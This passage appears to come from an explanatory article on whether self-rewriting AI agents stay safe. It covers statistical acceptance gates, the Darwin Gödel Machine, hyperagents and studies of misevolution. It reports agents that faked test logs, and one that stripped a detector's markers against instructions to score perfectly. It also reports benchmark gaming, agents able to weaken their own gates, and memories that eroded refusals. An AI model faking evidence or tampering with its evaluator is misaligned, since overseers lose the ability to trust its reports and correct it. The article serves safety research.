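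The experiments used 52 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With the full set of mechanisms, one model solved 28 tasks instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the gain could be chance. To save time, these runs left out the gate on harness edits, the part built on the Statistical Gödel Machine, so the results are not evidence that the gate works. This paper is also a preprint.

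### Why a better score doesn't mean a safer agent

A test can correctly certify that a rewrite raises an agent's average score even when the rewrite makes the agent more dangerous. Suppose the van's old policy scores 0.8 on every trip. A rewrite makes the van faster and scores 0.81 on 199 trips out of 200, but on the other trip the van hits somebody and the score is 0. The new average is about 0.806, so with enough trips the test will probably accept the rewrite. Wu and colleagues state that their method doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses or correct a badly chosen objective.

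The owner could instead use a score that is 1 if nobody gets hurt and 0 otherwise. The gate would accept only rewrites that reduce harm, so it would reject one that made the van faster without changing the rate of harm. She could let the gate accept rewrites that raise the rate of harm by at most 0.1 percentage points, but after 50 rewrites, the rate could have risen by 5 points. To stop this drift, she could compare every rewrite with the original policy instead of with the policy it would replace.

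She could also require direct evidence that harm is rare. To show that a rewrite hurts someone on fewer than one trip in 10,000, the first test in the series would need about 37,000 harmless trips in a row, and the tenth about 77,000. Passing would certify safety only for that policy under the test conditions.

A test of the current policy may also miss damage to the agent's ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. If the agent gradually gives less weight to corrections, it can keep passing the same tests while becoming harder to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue that a safe agent must therefore remain teachable as well as behave acceptably now. This is a position paper in the proceedings of the peer-reviewed International Conference on Machine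 Learning, and its evidence for the mechanism is a small synthetic study.

### When rewriting destroys the ability to learn

The same researchers had already studied which rewrites preserve an agent's ability to learn from data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider every predictor that an agent could reach through the rewrites its decision rule allows. The *capacity* of this set is the largest number of examples that its predictors can label in every possible way. (Statisticians call this the VC dimension.)

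In their example, an agent sees a number x between −1 and 1 and answers yes or no according to the sign of a polynomial in x. A polynomial of degree d can change its answer at up to d points, and the capacity for degree d is d + 1. Polynomials of degree 19 can therefore match any labels, even random ones, on 20 recorded examples with different values of x.

Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the recorded examples, so an agent that judges rewrites by this fit may keep raising the degree, and each rewrite will look reasonable. Once the degree is high enough, a perfect fit to the examples is no evidence that the predictions will be right elsewhere. Changing the training algorithm but not the degree doesn't cause this problem, because the set of possible predictors stays the same.

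The main theorem is that learning guarantees continue to hold exactly when the capacity of the whole reachable set of predictors is bounded. The guarantee is that, for any data distribution, a known number of examples is enough to find a predictor almost as good as the best one in the set. If the capacity is at most K, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to K. If the capacity is unbounded, then for any number of examples there are larger collections that the predictors can label in every possible way, so the labels already seen don't constrain the rest.

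Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent separately is not enough. A version that contains only one fixed predictor has zero capacity, but an agent that can rewrite itself into any such version can reach every predictor.

To keep the capacity bounded, Wang and colleagues propose a *two-gate rule*. Before seeing the validation data, the owner fixes a family of predictors with a capacity of at most K. The agent's starting version must belong to this family, and the agent accepts a rewrite only if:

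1. the new version's predictors all belong to the family
2. its error on the validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here ε bounds the gap between measured and true error for every predictor in the family, with a stated confidence, and τ is the improvement the owner wants. The measured errors of the old and new versions can each be wrong by at most ε, so if the measured error falls by 2ε + τ, the true error falls by at least τ.

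For n validation examples and an error probability of δ, ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). If we ignore constant factors, ε is about 1.1 percentage points for a capacity K of 10, an error probability of 5% and 100,000 examples. A rewrite would then have to reduce the measured error by 2.3 points plus τ.

Unlike the tests in a Statistical Gödel Machine, this rule lets the agent reuse the same validation data for any number of rewrites without dividing up an error budget, because ε covers the entire family. But the agent can accept only a limited number of rewrites. If the true error starts at 20%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 5%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 15.

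All of this assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover policy-induced shift. It also assumes that the agent can't weaken either gate. Wang and colleagues claim that without a bound on capacity, nobody can guarantee good generalisation for every distribution. They don't dispute that large neural networks often generalise well despite their high capacity. Their paper is marked "Reviewed on OpenReview", a public peer-review site.

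Even when the guarantee holds, it covers prediction error, not safety. A family of predictors can have low capacity and still contain only dangerous ones.

### Can a gate accept useful rewrites forever?

Keeping the total risk finite forces a gate to become stricter over time, and a strict gate also turns away good rewrites. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can avoid stagnation. Let δ_n be the probability that it accepts an unsafe rewrite at step n, and let T_n be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the gate to meet two conditions over an endless series:

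- the sum of all δ_n is finite, which limits the total risk
- the sum of all T_n is infinite, so the agent never stops improving.

The paper studies gates that use measured features to classify rewrites as safe or unsafe. If a safe rewrite and an unsafe one can have the same features, no such gate can accept every safe rewrite and reject every unsafe one.

Let p be the probability density of the features for safe rewrites and q the density for unsafe ones. A gate that accepts the features in a region A accepts a safe rewrite with probability

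T = ∫_A (p/q) q dx.

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals of products, gives for any α above 1

T ≤ C × δ^(1 − 1/α), where C = (∫ (p/q)^α q dx)^(1/α).

C depends on how much the two groups overlap, not on the gate. Suppose the features reduce to one score that follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and a *separation* of 1 between the two averages. With α = 3, the bound becomes T ≤ 2.72 × δ^(2/3). If δ_n is 1/n², then T_n is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These limits add up to about 9.8, so even if every proposed rewrite is safe, the expected number accepted is less than ten.

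This impossibility result covers risks that shrink at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. It doesn't cover some slower schedules whose total risk is still finite, such as 1/(n ln² n). With those schedules, a gate may be able to accept safe rewrites forever.

Scrivens also calculates the most that any gate can achieve in a limited number of steps. Suppose a million rewrites share a total risk of 1, so that each unsafe rewrite passes with a probability of one in a million. The gate must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average score of unsafe rewrites. If safe rewrites score one standard deviation higher on average, the threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above their average, and only about 87 in a million of them pass. According to Scrivens, a gate based on proofs would accept about 500,000 rewrites over the same period.

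However, the ceiling depends strongly on the separation. The same formula gives:

| Separation | Most acceptances from a million safe rewrites |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, a companion paper, Scrivens (2026) measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three simulated control tasks. The gates had to judge each rewrite from the network's weights, without running it. One gate, a deep network, classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but in use it accepted unsafe rewrites almost as readily as safe ones. These experiments are good evidence against judging a policy by its weights alone, but they don't show that a gate has to fail if it runs the new policy and observes its behavior. Scrivens describes the theoretical paper as a preprint, and the companion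 paper names no journal or conference.

### Longer tests

A gate that runs each rewrite can increase the separation by running it for longer. Suppose a useful rewrite raises the van's average score per trip by 0.1 standard deviations, and a useless one doesn't change it. After n trips, their average scores differ by 0.1√n standard errors. The separation is 1 after 100 trips and 3 after 900.

The impossibility theorem assumes that the overlap between the two groups doesn't shrink. Its extension to changing conditions requires a single limit on how distinguishable the groups can become, and an agent that keeps lengthening its tests eventually exceeds any such limit.

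To see how much longer the tests need to be, suppose the owner divides a budget of 0.05 in proportion to 1/k² and wants each useful rewrite to have a 50% chance of passing. Test k gets an error rate of 0.05 × 6/(π²k²). If a useless rewrite scores more than z_k standard deviations above zero with this probability, the test needs (z_k/0.1)² trips:

| Test | Permitted error rate | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|
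| 1st | 3% | 350 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 1,200 |
| 1,000th | 0.000003% | 2,900 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.000000000003% | 5,600 |

The total risk never exceeds 5%, and every useful rewrite has a 50% chance of passing, no matter how late it comes. Both of Scrivens's conditions therefore hold if "safe" and "unsafe" are replaced with "useful" and "useless". The tests grow slowly because the tail of a bell curve shrinks very quickly, so raising the threshold slightly greatly reduces the chance of error.

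These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. A formula by Wu and colleagues works for any scores between −1 and 1, but it requires more trips. For an average gain of 0.1, the first test takes about 1,460 trips and the thousandth about 4,990. The number of trips grows as slowly as it does under the bell-curve assumption.

The first thousand tests in the table still need roughly 2.5 million trips in total. Improvements also tend to get smaller as an agent gets better, and halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of trips needed to test it.

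Stagnation becomes a problem if the agent can't lengthen its tests. Wu and colleagues calculated how often the best possible test limited to 512 comparisons would accept a rewrite that raises the average score by 0.1. At an error rate of 5%, it accepts the rewrite 73% of the time. An error budget allows later tests lower error rates, so acceptance falls to 15% by the tenth test and 4% by the fortieth. They also prove that if the evidence available to each test stays limited, the agent will almost certainly accept only finitely many rewrites.

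### Behaviour that the tests never trigger

Longer tests don't help if safe and unsafe rewrites behave identically in them. Suppose a rewrite makes the van brake too late on ice, and the owner tests it only in summer. The separation between this rewrite and a safe one that drives the same way in summer is zero, even after a million trips. A gate that relies on these tests must accept both equally often, so any limit on how often it accepts the dangerous rewrite applies equally to the safe one.

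More tests of the same kind also wouldn't have revealed the CoinRun agents' wrong goal, as long as the coin stayed at the end of every level. They wouldn't expose an agent that can recognise a test and behaves differently outside it, either. In these cases the owner needs different test conditions, and she can use a causal model to find some, such as reducing the effect of the van's brakes. But an error budget can't show whether she has thought of all the conditions that matter.

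### Accepting only small, proved changes

Scrivens proposes a gate that accepts rewrites by proof instead of by classification. The proof covers every policy close enough to one that is already safe, like the certified regions of weights that SafeAdapt computes.

Suppose a robot following its current policy stays at least m away from every obstacle in a listed set of situations. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that changing the policy's weights by a distance D moves the robot's path by at most L × D. Any policy whose weights are inside the ball of radius r = m/L around the current weights then avoids those obstacles too. The gate only has to check that a rewrite moves the weights by less than r. If m and L are correct, it never accepts an unsafe rewrite.

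In the companion experiments, Scrivens tried this on a simulated robot with 240 weights. The margin was 0.326 and the estimated constant was 44.57, so the radius was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed rewrites, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds to simulate the robot.

But the comparison with classifiers is uneven because the two were tested on different rewrites. Those given to the classifiers typically moved the weights by about 0.15, or 21 times the radius of the ball, and the ball gate would have rejected nearly all of them. The ball gate's 500 acceptances came from rewrites about 30 times smaller, and a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well on those.

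An agent can go further by drawing a new ball around each new policy, as with SafeAdapt's boxes. Ten such moves improved a simulated robot arm without any unsafe policy being accepted. But each new ball requires another full safety check, so the fast gate reduces the number of full checks without eliminating them.

The guarantee also depends on a valid value of L. Scrivens calculated proven values of L for networks with up to 17,408 weights. At that size, the proven value was about 770 times the estimate, which makes the ball about 770 times smaller.

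In Scrivens's test on the language model GPT-2, the agent could change 147,456 added weights. A rewrite counted as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. Scrivens estimated L by measuring how perplexity changed along 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five as a precaution, which gave L = 0.168. All 50 rewrites sampled inside the ball were safe, and the gate accepted an estimated 35% of safe rewrites overall.

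As Scrivens acknowledges, the claim that this gate never accepts an unsafe rewrite therefore holds only if the estimate is high enough. A hundred random directions can easily miss the most harmful direction in a space of 147,456 dimensions. On their own, 50 safe samples show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of rewrites sampled this way are unsafe.

The experiment also didn't test the edge of the region the formula allows. Dividing the margin by L gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. Within this smaller ball, perplexity rose by at most about 0.05, so the sampled rewrites hardly changed how well the model predicted text.

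Low perplexity is also a poor definition of safety, since a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice. In a later test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, Scrivens replaced a simple safety check with a stricter one that used 50 prompts, and found 20 violations the simple check had missed. If a policy passes an inadequate check, a ball around it contains other policies that would also pass, and they may all share the fault the check missed.

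## What has happened to safety in systems that already rewrite themselves?

Agents that rewrite themselves have usually become better at their tasks, but most tests for harm showed that they also became less safe. These agents adopt a change because it raised a score or seemed useful, without having to prove that it is safe.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls self-modifying agents self-evolving when the changes come from their own experience. Suppose a delivery company plans its routes with an agent built on a language model. The agent could train the model on its own past plans, which changes the weights. It could instead save notes about past trips in a memory, write small programs to use as tools, or change its workflow, for example by drafting three plans and choosing the best. It could also rewrite the rest of the code around the model.

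### Benchmark scores instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. They start with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model's weights never change. Each round has five steps:

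1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt 200 in total.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

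A child can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent did so, and a gate that accepts only improvements would have rejected both.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the original agent. The improvements included more precise file editing and a workflow that makes several attempts and uses another model to choose the best.

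Luck doesn't explain this result, although if all 80 new agents had a true success rate of 20%, the best of them would still score about 33% on 60 tasks by chance. With a newer underlying model, the original agent solved 19% of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The evolved agent also solved 28.9% of a different benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original.

The score counts only solved tasks, so the loop does not select for safety. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-improvement could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations if the benchmark leaves out safety. They ran every agent in a sandbox with time limits and restricted network access, monitored the changes, and kept a record of each agent's ancestry. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

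Later systems change how agents are selected or when they rewrite themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools as it works. Live-SWE-Agent's rewrites can take effect before anyone has benchmarked them.

### Faking the evidence

Some agents produced false evidence of success. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, describes an agent that was supposed to test its code but instead wrote a fake log showing that the tests had passed. The agent later read this log and treated its changes as tested.

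The researchers then gave the system a new score for how rarely an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. Many of the resulting agents fixed the problem, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers caught this because they had a record of every change.

A stricter statistical test would not have helped, because the agent's score really was perfect. Part of the evaluator was in code the agent could edit, and the agent had changed the evidence, like an agent that uses a delusion box.

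An agent may be able to cheat on a benchmark without editing the evaluator. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) cites BenchJack, which achieved near-perfect scores on most of ten agent benchmarks without solving a task.

### Rewriting the procedure that proposes rewrites

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns benchmark logs into an instruction about what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

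Hyperagents were tested on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of 100 rounds.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0% | 0.116 |
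| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored zero on the papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The hyperagents' advantage over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. But they also developed general methods, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. Meta agents from these runs later produced better graders of mathematical proofs, a task on which the initial meta agent had made almost no progress.

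A sound gate works no matter what procedure proposes the rewrites, so an editable meta agent doesn't by itself invalidate a safety guarantee. In the main experiments, the hyperagents couldn't edit the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents, and the researchers used sandboxes and human oversight.

However, they also tried letting the system improve the rule for choosing parents, and they note that a fully self-referential system could also edit its evaluation. Such a system could weaken its own gate, as the pond robot proposed to do.

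### Training on self-made tasks

A self-modifying agent can become less safe even when none of its changes is meant to cause harm. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this *misevolution* in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and look for it in agents' weights, memory, tools and workflows.

Some self-modifying models update their weights by training on tasks they made themselves. In one such method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model tested from this method became less safe, including on requests unrelated to coding. In runs of 200 training steps, with a safety test every 10 steps, the decline was gradual. It occurred even when the self-made data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

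SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, also became less safe. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions, which it had previously refused, and stopped avoiding phishing sites. Jiang reports that its rate of completed unsafe actions on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. That figure probably comes from the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

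### When a memory becomes a rule

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software faults for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies but only 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other 25% of cases with the saved strategies, it neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

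A certified region of weights, like SafeAdapt's, would not have detected this, because the weights did not change. A proof covering every possible input to the model would still hold, since saved strategies are also input, but nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

In another test, the researchers wrote memories of past cases for seven leading models and built a misleading pattern into them. In one example, reassuring patients and suggesting deep breaths had earned good ratings, so the agent gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Several models chose the action with the best past ratings over the user's interests in more than 60% of cases. Without memories, none of the models did anything unsafe in these cases. The test shows that agents will follow misleading patterns, but not how often such patterns arise in practice.

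They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which an agent built up its own memory. It stayed about equally safe until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then started to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the timing is approximate, but a test at round 50 would have given the agent's owner little warning.

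*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies the same problem without misleading examples. Its agents keep the same model and gather experience on harmless tasks before they receive harmful instructions. Jiang's survey reports that this experience, from web and household tasks, made later attacks more successful.

### Tools and workflows

A tool that is safe for one task may be dangerous when an agent reuses it for another. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues first gave agents a harmless task that could lead them to write a tool, such as a program for unpacking archives. They then gave the agents a similar task with a hidden danger, such as unpacking an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder.

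Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. These figures don't show how much harm self-modification added, because they include no comparison with agents that wrote no reusable tools.

Agents also rarely noticed malicious code in external tools. When the researchers hid such code in copies of popular software projects, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the copies.

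The workflow test used AFlow, which searches for a better sequence of steps. AFlow started with a single model call and ended with a workflow that makes three attempts and combines them. The refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to select the more detailed answer, which was often the more harmful one.

A harmless-looking workflow can lower the refusal rate by making three attempts and refusing only if all three are refusals. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the workflow's refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%. That is close to the measured rate, but it is only a rough explanation because real attempts at the same request aren't independent. A proof that each step is acceptable on its own would not cover how the workflow combines them.

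### How much the repairs restored

Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs, but none fully restored safety. They instructed the agent with a memory to treat its notes as references rather than rules, and they added an instruction to consider safety to the workflow's combining step.

| | Before | After self-modification | After repair | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
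| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

In a model that had changed its own weights, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Telling agents to check outside software before using it produced the largest improvement, raising the refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69% in one model and from 2.7% to 68.5% in another. The owner would also need to know how many harmless projects the agents now refuse.

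The researchers propose automatically scanning each new tool that an agent writes and checking it again whenever an agent reuses it. They haven't tested this.

### Comparing an agent with an unchanged copy

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-modifying agent with a copy that couldn't change. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The self-modifying agent first did five everyday tasks, during which it could change its standing instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then froze it and gave both agents five new tasks, each with a safe way to complete it.

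Across three models, the self-modifying agents completed 47% of the new tasks and the copies 36%. But the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none.

The zero comes partly from how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tasks that the unchanged agent had handled safely and then revised them, looking for versions that only the self-modifying agent failed. The results for all 3,435 candidate tasks give a fairer comparison:

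| Result | Candidate tasks |
|---|---|
| Neither agent failed | 2,088 |
| Both failed | 591 |
| Only the self-modifying agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unchanged copy failed | 242 |

On these tasks, the self-modifying agents failed 32% of the time and the copies 24%. Even this gap may overstate the true difference, because the candidates came from a search for failures by self-modifying agents. Chance also accounts for some of the differences, since a language model can respond differently each time it is given the same task.

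In the selected tests, agents that changed their tools failed most often (56%), followed by those that changed their instructions (39%) and those that changed their memory (37%). One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked to.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent responds. For one model, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. A faulty tool can cause harm even if the agent's reasoning for using it looks harmless.

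### Where safety held or improved

Self-modification can make an agent safer. In 242 of the SEABench candidates, the unchanged copy of the agent failed and the self-modified one did not. Many variants of the Darwin Gödel Machine stopped fabricating tool use once it counted in their score. Most of these studies were designed to find failures, so they don't show how often self-modification leaves safety intact.

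A fixed source of feedback may help keep self-modifying systems safe. Jiang describes FailBank, a safety-oriented system whose proposals come from a teacher fixed in advance. This leaves open whether an agent that supplies its own feedback can stay safe. Jiang also describes a simulated run of SEAR, a robot system, in which the agent built and saved a verifier that was wrong on 91% of later attempts.

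Some evidence also suggests that gates prevent bad updates. In one robot-learning system in Jiang's survey, a gate rejected the first new policy on four tasks. When the researchers deployed every new policy anyway, performance fell below that of the original policy on three of the four. This result concerns task success, not safety.

### What happens inside AI laboratories

Leading AI laboratories already use models to help build later models, but people still make the main decisions. Several laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*). No disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent has to approve its successors by proof, so it doesn't yet apply to how these laboratories are known to work.

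A laboratory can offer a *safety case* instead of a proof. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a training process that relies on AI, the argument would have to cover how much of the work AI did, what the AI could change and who checked the results.

Outsiders would currently find such an argument hard to check. According to Sarma and colleagues, laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements came from AI's ideas. They also warn that AI research agents have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over such an agent could subtly influence later systems. A safety case would therefore have to show that the agent can't alter the tests for its successors, which is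 harder when the agent helps write the laboratory's code.

### Which assumptions of the theorems hold?

Present systems meet few of the assumptions behind the formal results:

| Assumption | Present systems |
|---|---|
| The agent can't change its evaluator | Holds in the main hyperagent experiments, but failed when a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the detector's markers |
| Every decision uses fresh test examples | Fails in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which reuses its benchmark tasks |
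| The score measures safety | Usually fails, because most scores measure only success at the task |
| The possible successors belong to a limited class | Fails for agents that can rewrite themselves as any Python program |
| Small changes to the agent cause small changes in behaviour | Failed in the customer-service simulation |
| A safeguard works whatever code the agent runs | Holds for a sandbox if the agent can't escape it |

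Some of these assumptions would be easy to meet. Developers could move the evaluator out of the agent's reach and keep some tasks for a final test, as in the hyperagent experiments. They could also require each new agent to pass a safety test before it joins the archive. Limiting the possible successors would have a bigger downside, because the freedom to write any program lets these agents invent new tools and workflows.

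A sandbox gives stronger assurance than the other measures because, like a shield, it doesn't depend on the agent's code. But it protects only what is outside the sandbox. A personal assistant has to read real email and send real messages, so it would be useless in a sealed sandbox.

The theorem that realistic agents keep their goals doesn't cover the customer-service agent either, because that agent never evaluated how a new memory would change its behaviour. To prevent such changes, the owner would have to test every new memory as a proposed rewrite before the agent could use it.
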